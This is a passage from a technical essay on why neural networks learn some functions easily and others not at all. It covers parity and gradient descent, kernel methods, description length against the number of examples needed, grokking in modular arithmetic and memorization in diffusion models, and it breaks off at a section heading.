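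*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) instead says that smooth activations like tanh have a stronger bias, because ReLU networks can form sharp kinks. The size of the weights may explain the disagreement, since many of the weights that Teney and colleagues tested were larger than the usual starting weights.

The training objective matters too. In an experiment in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a network was slow to start learning the high frequencies but eventually learned them because errors there counted more in the loss.

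Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions, show less spectral bias than standard networks, according to *Singularity Formation* (2026). But *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that the bias returns when the inputs are successive values of a time series, which are strongly correlated.

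## Can a network learn a rule with a long description and apply it to new inputs?

A network that fits random labels, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, has learned nothing it can apply to new inputs. Testing whether description length itself makes a function hard to learn requires rules that have long descriptions but also apply to new inputs, such as smooth rules with many random coefficients. Ordinary training can teach a network many of these rules from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of coefficients, but it fails on some rules that can be written in one line of code.

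### A long rule and a short one

Suppose a linear rule computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each coefficient is a random whole number from −64 to 63. Each coefficient takes 7 bits to specify because it has 128 possible values, so the rule's description length is almost certainly about 7,000 bits.

Gradient descent finds these coefficients easily. Write wᵢ for a correct coefficient and vᵢ for the model's current one. On an input x, the model's output is too high by

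(v₁ − w₁)x₁ + (v₂ − w₂)x₂ + … + (v₁₀₀₀ − w₁₀₀₀)x₁₀₀₀.

If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for vᵢ is this sum times xᵢ. Averaged over all inputs, the terms with other coefficients vanish because xᵢxⱼ is +1 as often as −1. This leaves vᵢ − wᵢ, the error in that coefficient. Each coefficient can therefore move to its correct value whether or not the others are right.

In a finite sample the other terms don't cancel completely. Even so, 1,000 examples with linearly independent inputs give 1,000 equations, which is enough to determine the 1,000 coefficients. With 500 examples, gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero captures about half of the rule's variance. With 2,000, it needs about 80 steps on the whole sample to reduce the errors in the coefficients to 1% of their initial size, according to a standard estimate for random matrices. A rule with twice as many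 coefficients needs about twice as many examples.

The short rule is a parity function. Write the inputs as zeros and ones instead, and let the label be 1 if the number of ones among the first 500 bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. In Python this is `lambda x: sum(x[:500]) % 2`, which is 26 characters, or 208 bits, about 1/34 of the length of the linear rule. (Whether parity is also short in other programming languages is a matter for a later section.)

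A network with only 501 hidden neurons can compute this parity. The sum of the 500 bits is a whole number from 0 to 500, and the earlier construction needs one threshold for each of these 501 values. But ordinary gradient training doesn't find such a network.

### Why the gradient is almost the same for every parity

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks on parities of random subsets of d bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to compute any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

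Learning only part of a parity rule doesn't improve accuracy. A model that uses 499 of the right 500 bits gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a model that uses none of those bits. With the linear rule, getting 499 of the 500 coefficients right would give nearly correct outputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a theorem about gradients. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The average gradient for a parameter is then

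average of (output × sensitivity) − average of (label × sensitivity),

where the sensitivity is the change in the network's output per unit change in that parameter. Only the second average depends on the target. It measures how strongly the sensitivity, as a function of the input, correlates with the target parity.

There are 2^d parities on d bits, and any two of them agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero. They therefore behave like perpendicular directions. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to the function's own average square. Call the total of these average squares over all parameters G². For a randomly chosen parity, the part of the gradient that depends on the target then has an expected squared length of at most

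G² / 2^d.

For 30 bits, this part has a typical length of G/32,768. Sampling noise in a batch of B examples is about G/√B, so one step would need roughly a billion examples for this part to be as large as the noise. There are about 2.7 × 10^299 candidate subsets of 500 bits out of 1,000, and the typical length is then about 10^−150 times G. A 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, so rounding errors would be far larger than this part.

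The theorem applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. A related theorem covers periodic functions of a weighted sum whose weight vector is unknown and points in a random direction. The last digit of a pixel sum, the short rule from the beginning, is also a periodic function of a weighted sum, but its weights are all equal.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the parity is hard to learn because the subset is chosen at random. If the designer knows the subset in advance, a suitable network can learn the parity. But the program's short description of the subset, "the first 500", doesn't help an ordinary network. Its random starting weights are drawn the same way for every input position, so the parity of the first 500 bits is as hard for it to learn as the parity of any other 500.

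Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that training can fail on this kind of fixed target. Their target is the parity of the first k of d bits, where k is at least half of d. They use a two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian starting weights and train it with the average gradient over all inputs plus a little random noise. The loss rewards correlation between output and label. If the number of training steps grows only as a power of d, the accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount that shrinks exponentially with d. The proof doesn't cover other losses, but in their experiments, networks trained with a more common classification loss also failed to learn the parity at large d.

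The number of relevant bits matters much more than the length of the program. Changing `x[:500]` to `x[:3]` shortens the program by only two characters, but gradient descent can learn the parity of 3 bits. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that about d^(k−1) examples are enough to learn the parity of k of d input bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 3 bits out of 1,000, that is about a million examples.

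### Starting weights that make parity learnable

The parity of all d bits is a special case. Abbe and colleagues show that a two-layer network can learn it if the hidden layer's starting weights are all +1 or −1. If the inputs are also +1 or −1, a neuron's total is d minus twice the number of positions where its weights and the input differ. Whether the number of differing positions is even or odd determines the parity of the input, apart from a sign that is fixed for each neuron. The hidden neurons' totals therefore determine the parity before training starts, and training only has to combine the neurons correctly.

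Adding Gaussian noise to the starting weights can prevent this learning. In experiments with 50 bits, networks still learned something when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2, but failed with more noise. With larger inputs, even those small amounts prevented learning. The method also doesn't extend to a rule that uses only the first 500 of 1,000 bits, because the irrelevant bits change each neuron's total too. The number of neurons in the proof grows roughly as d^(4+a), where a is the number of irrelevant bits.

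Abbe and Sandon (2020) give a much more general exception in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They construct starting weights that let SGD imitate any efficient learning algorithm, as long as each step uses a single example. The weights don't depend on the target, and the construction tolerates some noise. One such algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, which can learn parities when applied to odd and even instead of ordinary numbers. For any unknown parity on 1,000 bits, 1,020 random examples are enough to identify the bits it depends on, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

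A gradient from a single example can carry that example's bits into the weights, where a suitably designed network can process them. Averaging over a large batch destroys this information. Abbe and Sandon prove that with full gradients or sufficiently large batches, and a realistic amount of noise, a network of reasonable size cannot learn random parities of k bits in a reasonable number of steps, whatever its starting weights, unless k stays constant as the input grows. They also remark that there may be no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with a network that imitates it. The failure on parity therefore applies to ordinary starting weights and averaged gradients, but not to every possible use of SGD.

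### A sample of parity labels can still be memorized

The networks that fail to learn parity can still fit a finite list of parity labels, because a wide enough network fits any labels if no two inputs are parallel. Two random inputs of 1,000 bits, written as +1 and −1, are nearly perpendicular, which makes the fit fairly fast.

Suppose someone chooses the parity subset by tossing a coin for each of the 1,000 bits. In a small sample, the labels are then independent fair coin tosses, exactly like random labels, as long as no input is a sum of others modulo 2. After about 1,000 examples, further labels are predictable, but only to a learner that can solve the equations the examples provide.

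Abbe and colleagues observed this kind of memorization in some of their runs with the parity of 50 bits. They trained the network on a fixed sample until the training loss fell to 0.01, then tested it on new inputs. With noisier starting weights, test accuracy was lower, although the training loss still fell to 0.01.

### Which smooth rules come with a guarantee

For smooth rules, there are guarantees that cover both fitting and generalization. They use the earlier measure yᵀH⁻¹y, which bounds the test error and, for random labels, grows with the number of examples n. If a rule keeps it below some constant M, however large n is, then about M/ε² examples are enough for a test error of ε. Arora and colleagues show that for labels of the form α(β·x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number and x has length 1,

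√(yᵀH⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖^p,

where ‖β‖ is the length of the list of coefficients β. For a sum of such terms, the bounds add up. This covers linear rules, quadratic rules and many smooth functions that are infinite sums of even powers, such as cos(β·x) − 1.

For a linear rule, M is at most 9‖β‖². The number of coefficients, d, isn't in this formula but still affects the bound through the scale of the inputs. Since x has length 1, a typical output has size ‖β‖/√d. To keep the outputs the same size as d grows, ‖β‖² has to grow in proportion to d, and so does the number of examples the guarantee requires. For a given length of β, the bound is the same whether β contains 1,000 random coefficients or a single non-zero one.

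The cosine shows how strongly the guarantee depends on steepness. Adding up its terms gives a bound of 3‖β‖ sinh ‖β‖, where sinh grows exponentially. This is 3.5 for ‖β‖ = 1 and about 330,000 for ‖β‖ = 10. Because the number of examples depends on the square of the bound, the guarantee requires about nine billion times as many for the faster wave, although the two rules differ only by a tenfold scaling of the coefficients. These are upper bounds, so the faster wave may need far fewer examples. The bound increases with the wave's frequency, which is consistent with spectral bias.

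### Polynomials with many terms and with few

There are also lower bounds on the number of examples kernel methods need to learn polynomials. Kernel methods predict by comparing each new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, and a very wide network that stays near its starting weights behaves like a kernel method. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that a kernel method with noticeably fewer than d^k examples can fit at most a polynomial of degree k − 1. Any part of the target with degree k or higher remains as error.

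The theorem holds for each target separately, so it also covers targets with very short descriptions. For example, with d = 1,000, the target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on one coordinate and takes 26 characters of Python, as the parity did. A kernel method needs about d³, or a billion, examples to do better than always giving the same answer. A cubic polynomial with a random coefficient for every product of three coordinates has about 167 million coefficients, or 1.2 billion bits at 7 bits each. Its description is more than five million times as long, but a kernel method also needs about a billion examples for it, ignoring constants.

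This is because these kernels compare two inputs only through their inner product. Rotating all the inputs together leaves every inner product unchanged, so a kernel method cannot favour the first coordinate. It has to allow for cubic terms in every direction, even when the target has only one. Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations in 30 and 50 dimensions where the target was the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. Networks restricted to small changes around their starting weights did no better than a constant prediction.

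*How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) finds a similar barrier for inputs that aren't evenly spread over a sphere. The barrier is lower when the inputs vary mostly in a few directions that also determine the label. In that case, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) replace d with a smaller effective dimension in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* They found that kernels and two-layer networks had similar accuracy on 60,000 small pictures of clothing. When they added fine-grained noise, which spreads the variation over more directions, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks'.

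### Networks that find the relevant directions

A network whose hidden neurons change during training can do much better on the sparse targets. The simplest example is a target that is a single neuron with a non-polynomial activation function. The 2020 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues cites results showing that gradient training of one neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, or about 7,000 when d = 1,000. It also cites results showing that the corresponding kernel methods keep a substantial error even when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

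Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove a broader result for polynomials of degree p that depend on only r directions in the input space. They train a two-layer network in two stages:

1. One large gradient step changes the first-layer weights. The average gradient points into the space of relevant directions, so the neurons now respond mainly to those.
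2. The biases get new random values, and gradient descent then trains only the output weights.

This needs about d²r + dr^p examples, while kernel methods need about d^p. With 1,000 input dimensions (d), 3 relevant directions (r) and degree 4 (p), that is about 3 million examples instead of a trillion, ignoring constants. When the polynomial can use all d directions with arbitrary coefficients, any method needs about d^p examples, because there are about that many coefficients to find.

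The theorem requires the target's second derivatives, averaged over the inputs, to reveal all r directions. It doesn't cover x₁³ − 3x₁, because the second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero. Damian and colleagues show that without this condition, gradient methods need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials in a single direction, though they use a heuristic to get from their theorem to a number of examples.

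*Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) trains a single two-layer network to learn a function with a dense low-degree part and a sparse higher-degree part. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) reports that kernel methods can also adapt if they repeatedly change their measure of similarity.

The functions in these results can still have long descriptions. A polynomial in three directions has far fewer coefficients than a general one, but each direction can take many bits to specify. A single neuron with 1,000 random 7-bit weights has a description of about 7,000 bits, and gradient training still learns it from about d log d examples. The same kind of training fails to learn the parity of the first 500 bits, which has a description of only 208 bits. The ease of learning these functions depends on how few directions matter and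 on whether training can find those directions from early gradients.

### Copying a random network

Experiments with "teacher" networks test long rules that are neither linear nor polynomial. The experimenter gives the teacher random weights, uses the teacher to label inputs, and trains a second network, the student, on those labels. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy, 2022) used teachers with up to 128 inputs and one hidden layer of up to 128 ReLU neurons. The largest has 16,640 parameters, which take about 116,000 bits to describe at 7 bits each.

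They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 or 0.2 to the teacher's outputs. The students also had one hidden layer, and an automated search set its width. For each type of teacher, the experimenters doubled the number of examples until the student's average error fell below a target ε. The error was the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output, divided by 2σ². They ran each setting at least 32 times with new random teachers.

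For teachers with d inputs and M hidden neurons, the number of examples was close to

- 1.79 dM/ε when σ = 0.1;
- 1.11 dM/ε when σ = 0.2.

So the number of examples required grew almost in proportion to the number of weights in the teacher. With 128 inputs, 128 neurons, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 290,000 examples. The average squared error is then 0.002, or 0.4% of the teacher's average squared output. For very small ε, the students needed more examples than the formula predicts. Training went through each example about 1,900 times, counting every width that the search tried, and this number didn't rise with the number of examples. But each pass over an example took more computation for larger teachers, because their students were larger too.

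Zhu and colleagues contrast this with theorems showing that some networks with one hidden layer are extremely hard for gradient methods to copy. The results are consistent because the theorems concern the worst case, while the experiment concerns the average over random weights. For example, parity can also be computed by a network with one hidden layer, but that network's weights are very regular, and its output changes whenever any single bit in the subset flips. Random weights in a shallow network produce a much smoother function.

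But random weights don't guarantee an easy rule. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) reports experiments with teachers 2 to 20 layers deep and 10 million examples for each. The students had the same depth and width as the teacher or twice as much. Their scores were close to 1 (perfect) for shallow teachers and dropped rapidly to 0.5 (guessing) as depth increased.

For teachers whose neurons output only +1 or −1, a short calculation suggests why. A wide random layer of such neurons changes the correlation between two inputs from ρ to (2/π) arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.99 falls to 0.91 after one layer, 0.52 after three and 0.02 after ten, so a deep teacher gives almost unrelated answers to nearly identical inputs. A deeper teacher also has a longer description, but the shallow teachers show that length alone doesn't stop gradient descent from learning a rule.

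### How many bits does an approximation take?

One objection to these comparisons is that a student never recovers the exact rule. It learns an approximation, which may have a much shorter description than the rule. Counting 7 bits for every coefficient would then overstate what the student has learned.

Approximating the linear rule shortens its description only to a limited extent. Keeping the three leading bits of each 7-bit coefficient, and using the middle of the remaining range as its value, takes 3,000 bits and leaves an error of 1/64, or 1.6%, of the rule's variance. Rate-distortion theory, which deals with approximate codes, shows that any code with this error needs at least about 2,700 bits. So even the approximation is more than ten times as long as the parity program. Approximation doesn't help with parity, because a parity that leaves out one relevant bit predicts no better than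 guessing.

For smooth functions in general, the number of bits depends on the accuracy ε, the steepest slope L and the dimension d. Divide a cube with sides of length 1 into small cubes of width 2ε/L, and place a cone of height +ε or −ε in each. Every choice of signs gives a function with slope L, and two functions with different signs in some small cube differ by 2ε at its centre. No single approximation can come closer than ε to both, so each combination of signs needs its own approximation. Specifying one takes at least

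(L / 2ε)^d bits.

A slightly finer grid, with a few bits per cell, is also enough to describe any such function. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 10 bits in one dimension, 1,000 bits in three and 10 billion in ten. The objection is therefore right about smooth functions of a few variables, which have short approximate descriptions. In more dimensions, a smooth function can still need an extremely long description, even at low accuracy.

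Some functions of many variables have short approximations because most of their coefficients are tiny. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) reviews a class of such functions described by a number p. The error of the best approximation with s terms shrinks as s^(1/2−1/p), so fewer terms matter when p is smaller. No choice of samples or learning method can make the error from m samples shrink faster than m^(1/2−1/p). For p = ½, ten times as many samples can reduce the error by a factor of about 32.

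### Length costs data

Any learner needs enough examples to supply the bits of the rule that it doesn't already know. Suppose the rule is one of 2^K equally likely possibilities, the inputs don't depend on it, and each label can take 2^b values. A sample of n examples then has at most 2^(nb) possible lists of labels. For given inputs, a learner produces one answer for each list, so it can produce at most 2^(nb) different rules. Its chance of finding the right one is therefore at most 2^(nb−K), and reliable learning requires

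n ≥ K/b.

A learner that makes random choices does no better on average than one that doesn't. If the labels provide 10 fewer bits than K, the chance of success is below one in a thousand. When an approximation is enough, K is the number of bits needed to describe the approximation.

With the 7,000-bit linear rule, each label is a whole number, usually within a few thousand of zero, and carries at most about 12 bits. Any learner therefore needs at least about 570 examples to find all the coefficients. Gradient descent needs 1,000, less than twice the minimum. If the labels showed only whether the sum was positive, each would carry one bit, and the minimum would be 7,000 examples. A general smooth function in ten dimensions takes 10 billion bits to describe, as noted above, so learning it would require a billion examples even at 10 bits per label.

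Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, use rate-distortion theory to bound the number of examples from above. For random teachers with d inputs and M neurons, the best possible learner needs at most

((d + 1)M/ε) × log(M/(σ²ε))

examples. For the largest teachers of Zhu and colleagues, with σ and ε both 0.1, this is about 1.9 million, compared with the roughly 290,000 that training actually needed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that SGD is close to the best possible. The comparison is only suggestive, because an upper bound doesn't rule out a better learner, and they say that no tight lower bound is known for random teachers.

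For an unknown parity on 1,000 bits, K is 1,000 and each label carries one bit, so any learner needs about 1,000 examples. Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more. For the parity of the first 500 bits, a learner that tried programs in order of length would need even fewer. There are fewer than 2^209 programs of up to 208 bits. With 230 random examples, the chance that any of these programs fits all the labels but does no better than guessing on new inputs is below one in a million. But the search might have to try about 10^62 programs, which is infeasible. Gradient descent from ordinary starting weights can quickly fit the same 230 labels, but it fits them as it would fit random labels, and the network does no better than guessing on new inputs.

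## Given a short rule and a lookup table, which does training reach first?

Training can reach either one first. When some of the labels in a set of photographs are random, networks learn the patterns that many images share before they memorize the random labels. On small arithmetic tasks, they often memorize the training examples first and find the rule much later. The order depends on the size of the network, the size of the table and the training settings.

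### Patterns before noise

If a network memorized its training examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network 100 times, for one epoch each time, with new starting weights and a new order of examples. They counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When noise replaced the images, the error rates of different examples varied no more than chance would predict. With random labels, they varied slightly more, which fits the earlier finding that networks pick up some structure from the images even when the labels are random.

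Among 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, a few examples strongly influenced the loss later in training and most had little influence. In random data, nearly every example had a strong influence, as one would expect if the network has to store each one separately.

Arpit and colleagues tracked how the learned function changed during training by measuring its critical sample ratio. An image is critical if changing its pixels by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change the network's answer. The ratio is the share of critical images in a validation set, which the network doesn't train on. It rose gradually during training and was much higher for networks trained on noise.

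They then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on the validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. As training continued, the network fitted the random labels too, validation accuracy fell, and the critical sample ratio rose sharply. The network had learned the shared patterns before the exceptions, as the kernel calculation predicts, because the corrections from examples that share a pattern add up.

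However, the critical sample ratio reflects smoothness more than program length. Parity, for example, has a short program but is far from smooth. The experiment therefore shows that training reaches smooth functions before jagged ones, but not whether it reaches functions with short programs before those with long ones.

Regularization can hinder the fitting of random labels more than the learning of real patterns. Arpit and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularization at many strengths. For each kind, they compared how well the network fitted random labels with how well it classified new images after training on true labels. Dropout worked best, greatly reducing the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds images slightly altered to fool the network.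 Dropout seems to slow memorization more than it prevents it, since Inception V3 trained with dropout still fitted most of the random ImageNet labels.

### Fitting first and generalizing later

Division modulo a prime number is a better test of whether training favors short programs over tables than labeling photographs is, because nobody knows a short program that labels photographs correctly. Dividing a by b modulo p means finding the number c from 0 to p − 1 for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3.

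For p = 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible problems, since b can't be zero. A network that trains on half of them can store their answers as a table or learn a rule that also solves the other half. In Python, the rule is `lambda a, b: a * pow(b, -1, 113) % 113`, which is 38 characters, or 304 bits.

When a short rule and a lookup table would both fit the training data, a network sometimes fits that data quickly, fails on new problems for a long time, and then starts to solve them. This is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2021. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, by DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, a small transformer fitted its training set after a few hundred steps but didn't generalize until about step 100,000.

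Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network learns the table faster, but the rule needs smaller parameters to give equally confident answers. Once the network answers the training set correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. Training can therefore lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening the table. In a simulation with one adjustable weight for each solution, grokking appeared when the rule needed smaller parameters and was slower to learn. When the rule needed larger parameters than the table, the network never generalized, and when the two were equally fast to learn, it generalized at once.

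The weight norm a network needs for a table should grow with every example stored, while the norm it needs for the rule should stay the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed this for addition modulo 113 by measuring the norm for tables in networks trained on random labels, and the norm for the rule in networks trained on large sets of correct sums. So below some critical number of examples, the table should need a smaller norm than the rule.

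This led them to predict that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on all the sums until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as the theory predicts. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above the critical size. At least six of them generalized partially, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

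Parameter size differs from description length. At 1,500 examples, near the point where the two solutions have about the same parameter size, the table contains about 10,000 bits. The rule for addition, `lambda a, b: (a + b) % 113`, takes 208 bits in Python, so it would be shorter than the table from about 31 examples. A network can't encode the rule as compactly as Python does, so it would take more examples for the network's version of the rule to be shorter than the table. A network that drops the rule when trained on a smaller subset may therefore be replacing a short description with a much longer one.

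The account doesn't explain why the rule takes longer to learn. It also relies on weight decay, but grokking can happen without it, though more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker. In experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, however, networks without regularization never generalized.

DeMoss and colleagues also tracked an upper bound on the network's description length during training. They simplified the weights as far as they could without noticeably changing the training loss, then compressed them with gzip, a standard compression program. The compressed size rose while the network memorized and fell when it generalized. Without regularization, it rose and stayed high. In these runs, training reached the solution with the longer description first and moved to the shorter one only with weight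 decay. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simplification in modular arithmetic, but presents its explanation as a hypothesis, not a proof about SGD.

### Measuring the two learning times

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured how long each solution takes to learn. They trained two-layer transformers with about 17,000 to 30 million parameters. For each of the ten primes from 97 to 139, they trained on half of the division problems. They ran each setting ten times, for at most 5,000 epochs per run.

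The generalization time is the number of epochs until the network solves 99% of the problems outside the training set. To measure the memorization time, Song and Ye trained the same kind of network on random inputs with random labels, matched to the division problems in number of bits, until it got 99% of the labels right. As the network grows, three regimes appear:

- the smallest networks fit neither the training problems nor the others within the training budget;
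- somewhat larger networks generalize as soon as they fit the training set;
- still larger networks fit the training set first and generalize later, so they grok.

Many networks large enough to store the whole table, at the 0.785 bits per parameter mentioned earlier, generalized without delay. Grokking began at larger sizes, roughly where the memorization time drops below the generalization time. Across the ten primes, this crossing point predicted where grokking starts better than capacity alone did.

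The memorization time depends mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the table fills:

memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f) epochs, with f = bits in the table / (0.785 × parameters).

The formula is a fit to measurements with f between 0.018 and 0.51. Song and Ye suggest that the exponential arises because protecting each stored example removes a small fraction c/P of any further correction, where P is the number of parameters in the network. After n stored examples, the fraction left is (1 − c/P)^n, or about e^(−nc/P), so learning the last examples takes exponentially longer as n/P grows. If c is one less than the number of possible labels, the exponent would be about 13 for p = 113, close to the measured 11.11. Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data, and nobody has measured c directly.

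The generalization time follows a different pattern:

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11) epochs.

A network with twice as many parameters therefore learns the rule in slightly less than half the epochs. Weight decay also speeds this up. For p = 113, raising it from 0.01 to 1 cut the time to generalize by roughly a factor of ten.

### The example of p = 113

Half of the 12,656 problems is 6,328. The network chooses each output from 115 symbols, the 113 numbers and two signs, so each label takes log₂ 115, or 6.85 bits. The table therefore contains about 43,300 bits, over 140 times as many as the Python rule. By the capacity estimate, storing it takes about 55,000 parameters. The two formulas give these times:

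| Parameters | Share of capacity filled, f | Epochs to memorize the table | Epochs to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.50 | 3,200 | 240 |
| 550,000 | 0.10 | 37 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | 22 | 21 |

With 110,000 parameters, the network has room for twice the table, but it learns the rule about 13 times faster than the table. With a million parameters, the predicted times are almost equal. Neither description length nor capacity alone can explain this change, because in every row the rule fits in one line of code and the table has 43,300 bits, and all three networks have room for the table.

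Direct measurements support the memorization formula for most sizes. A network with 146,000 parameters took 814 epochs on average to memorize 6,328 random labels, and one with 1.54 million took 17, compared with predictions of about 800 and 18. The formula underestimates the time for smaller networks because it was fitted only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs. Two longer runs with 113,500 parameters took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about four times the predicted 2,700. The table's figure of 3,200 epochs is therefore probably much too low and understates the rule's lead at that size.

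For the larger networks, the formulas give results too close to settle the order. In one run, a network with about 550,000 parameters reached 99% accuracy on the training problems by epoch 55 and on the held-out problems by epoch 95. This is grokking, though the delay was only 40 epochs.

### No grokking beyond a certain prime

To predict where grokking begins, Song and Ye refitted the memorization formula without tables that fill less than 22% of the network's capacity. The new fit gives a memorization time of 2.94 × e^(15.5 f) epochs. With this fit, the two times cross at about 240,000 parameters for p = 113.

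Grokking starts in smaller networks than such crossings suggest. When Song and Ye located the crossings directly from the measured times, grokking began at sizes typically 32% below them. They count any delay between fitting the training set and generalizing as grokking, even a single epoch, as long as it occurs in every run. For p = 113, all ten runs with about 138,000 parameters fitted the training set at least two epochs before they generalized. A network of this size would need hundreds of epochs to memorize the table, but the formula for the rule predicts that it would learn the rule in fewer than 200. These networks probably fitted most of the training problems with the rule, so a two-epoch delay is weak evidence that they learned the table first.

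The formulas also predict that grokking stops for large primes. The number of bits in the table grows slightly faster than p², so a larger prime needs a larger network to memorize its table quickly, but a larger network also learns the rule faster. The memorization time can't fall below its minimum, about 3 epochs in the second fit, whereas the generalization time keeps falling as the network grows. Above a p of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the curves for the two times never meet, and no network should grok consistently.

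Tests on larger primes support the trend but not the exact boundary. Five combinations of prime and network size beyond the predicted limit, at the primes 173, 181 and 191, showed a delay in all ten runs. No network size tested did so at 193, 197 or 199, although at 197 eight of ten runs at one size had delays of one or two epochs. Direct measurements of the two learning times also show them crossing for several primes where the formulas predict no crossing.

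Changing the share of problems used for training gives a clearer test, because it changes the size of the table without changing the rule. With p = 197 and half of the problems, no tested network size grokked consistently. Grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the problems, about 210,000 with 30%, and about 110,000 with 25%. A smaller table is quicker to memorize, so a smaller network can memorize it before learning the rule.

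Song and Ye admit other limits. The distance between the crossing and the start of grokking varies with the training settings, so each setting needs its own calibration. When they varied the weight decay, grokking typically began 63% below the crossing. Their tests with different depths and scales of starting weights were inconclusive, because they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only a few cases. The generalization time may include some time spent memorizing. The random inputs may also be easier or harder to memorize than division problems with the same number of bits, as the earlier comparison of crowded and distant inputs would suggest.

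### Image generators learn the general pattern first

Diffusion models offer a similar comparison on photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to its training images, and it generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The best possible fit to the training data reproduces the training images. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that such a model therefore can't both fully memorize its training set and generate new images. By contrast, an image classifier can fit random labels on some images and still classify new ones well.

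Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. A network with 4 million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of photographs. The number of steps before it started copying training images was about 300 times the number of photographs, so the two times coincide at about 330 photographs. With 32,768 photographs, copying would start only after about 10 million steps, so stopping between 100,000 and 10 million steps gives a model that generates new faces.

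Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time before copying grew in proportion to the number of photographs even when they used every photograph in every step. The delay therefore doesn't arise simply because the network takes more steps to go through a larger set and sees each photograph less often. They attribute it to spectral bias. A function that reproduces the training photographs has to change sharply near each of them, while the function that describes faces in general is smoother.

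Increasing network size doesn't always favour the lookup table. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, a larger network shortened memorization much more than generalization over part of the range. With the photographs, doubling the width halved both the memorization time and the generalization time, so the number of photographs at which the two times are equal hardly changed.

A model may also learn only part of the general pattern before it starts to memorize. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained diffusion models on data from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. Before memorizing, the models learned only the lowest levels on moderately sized training sets, but the whole grammar on larger ones. Again, the time before memorization grew roughly in proportion to the size of the training set.

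Marion and Wu trained models with 3 to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and found that larger training sets delay memorization, while larger networks memorize sooner. They consider it largely settled that diffusion models in practical use don't memorize much because their training sets are large and training stops in time. What the models learn before that point is still an open question. A model trained on faces is unlikely to learn a short rule, since describing how faces vary probably takes many bits. In that case, training reaches a general pattern with a long description before it reaches the lookup table.

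### Networks made of lookup tables

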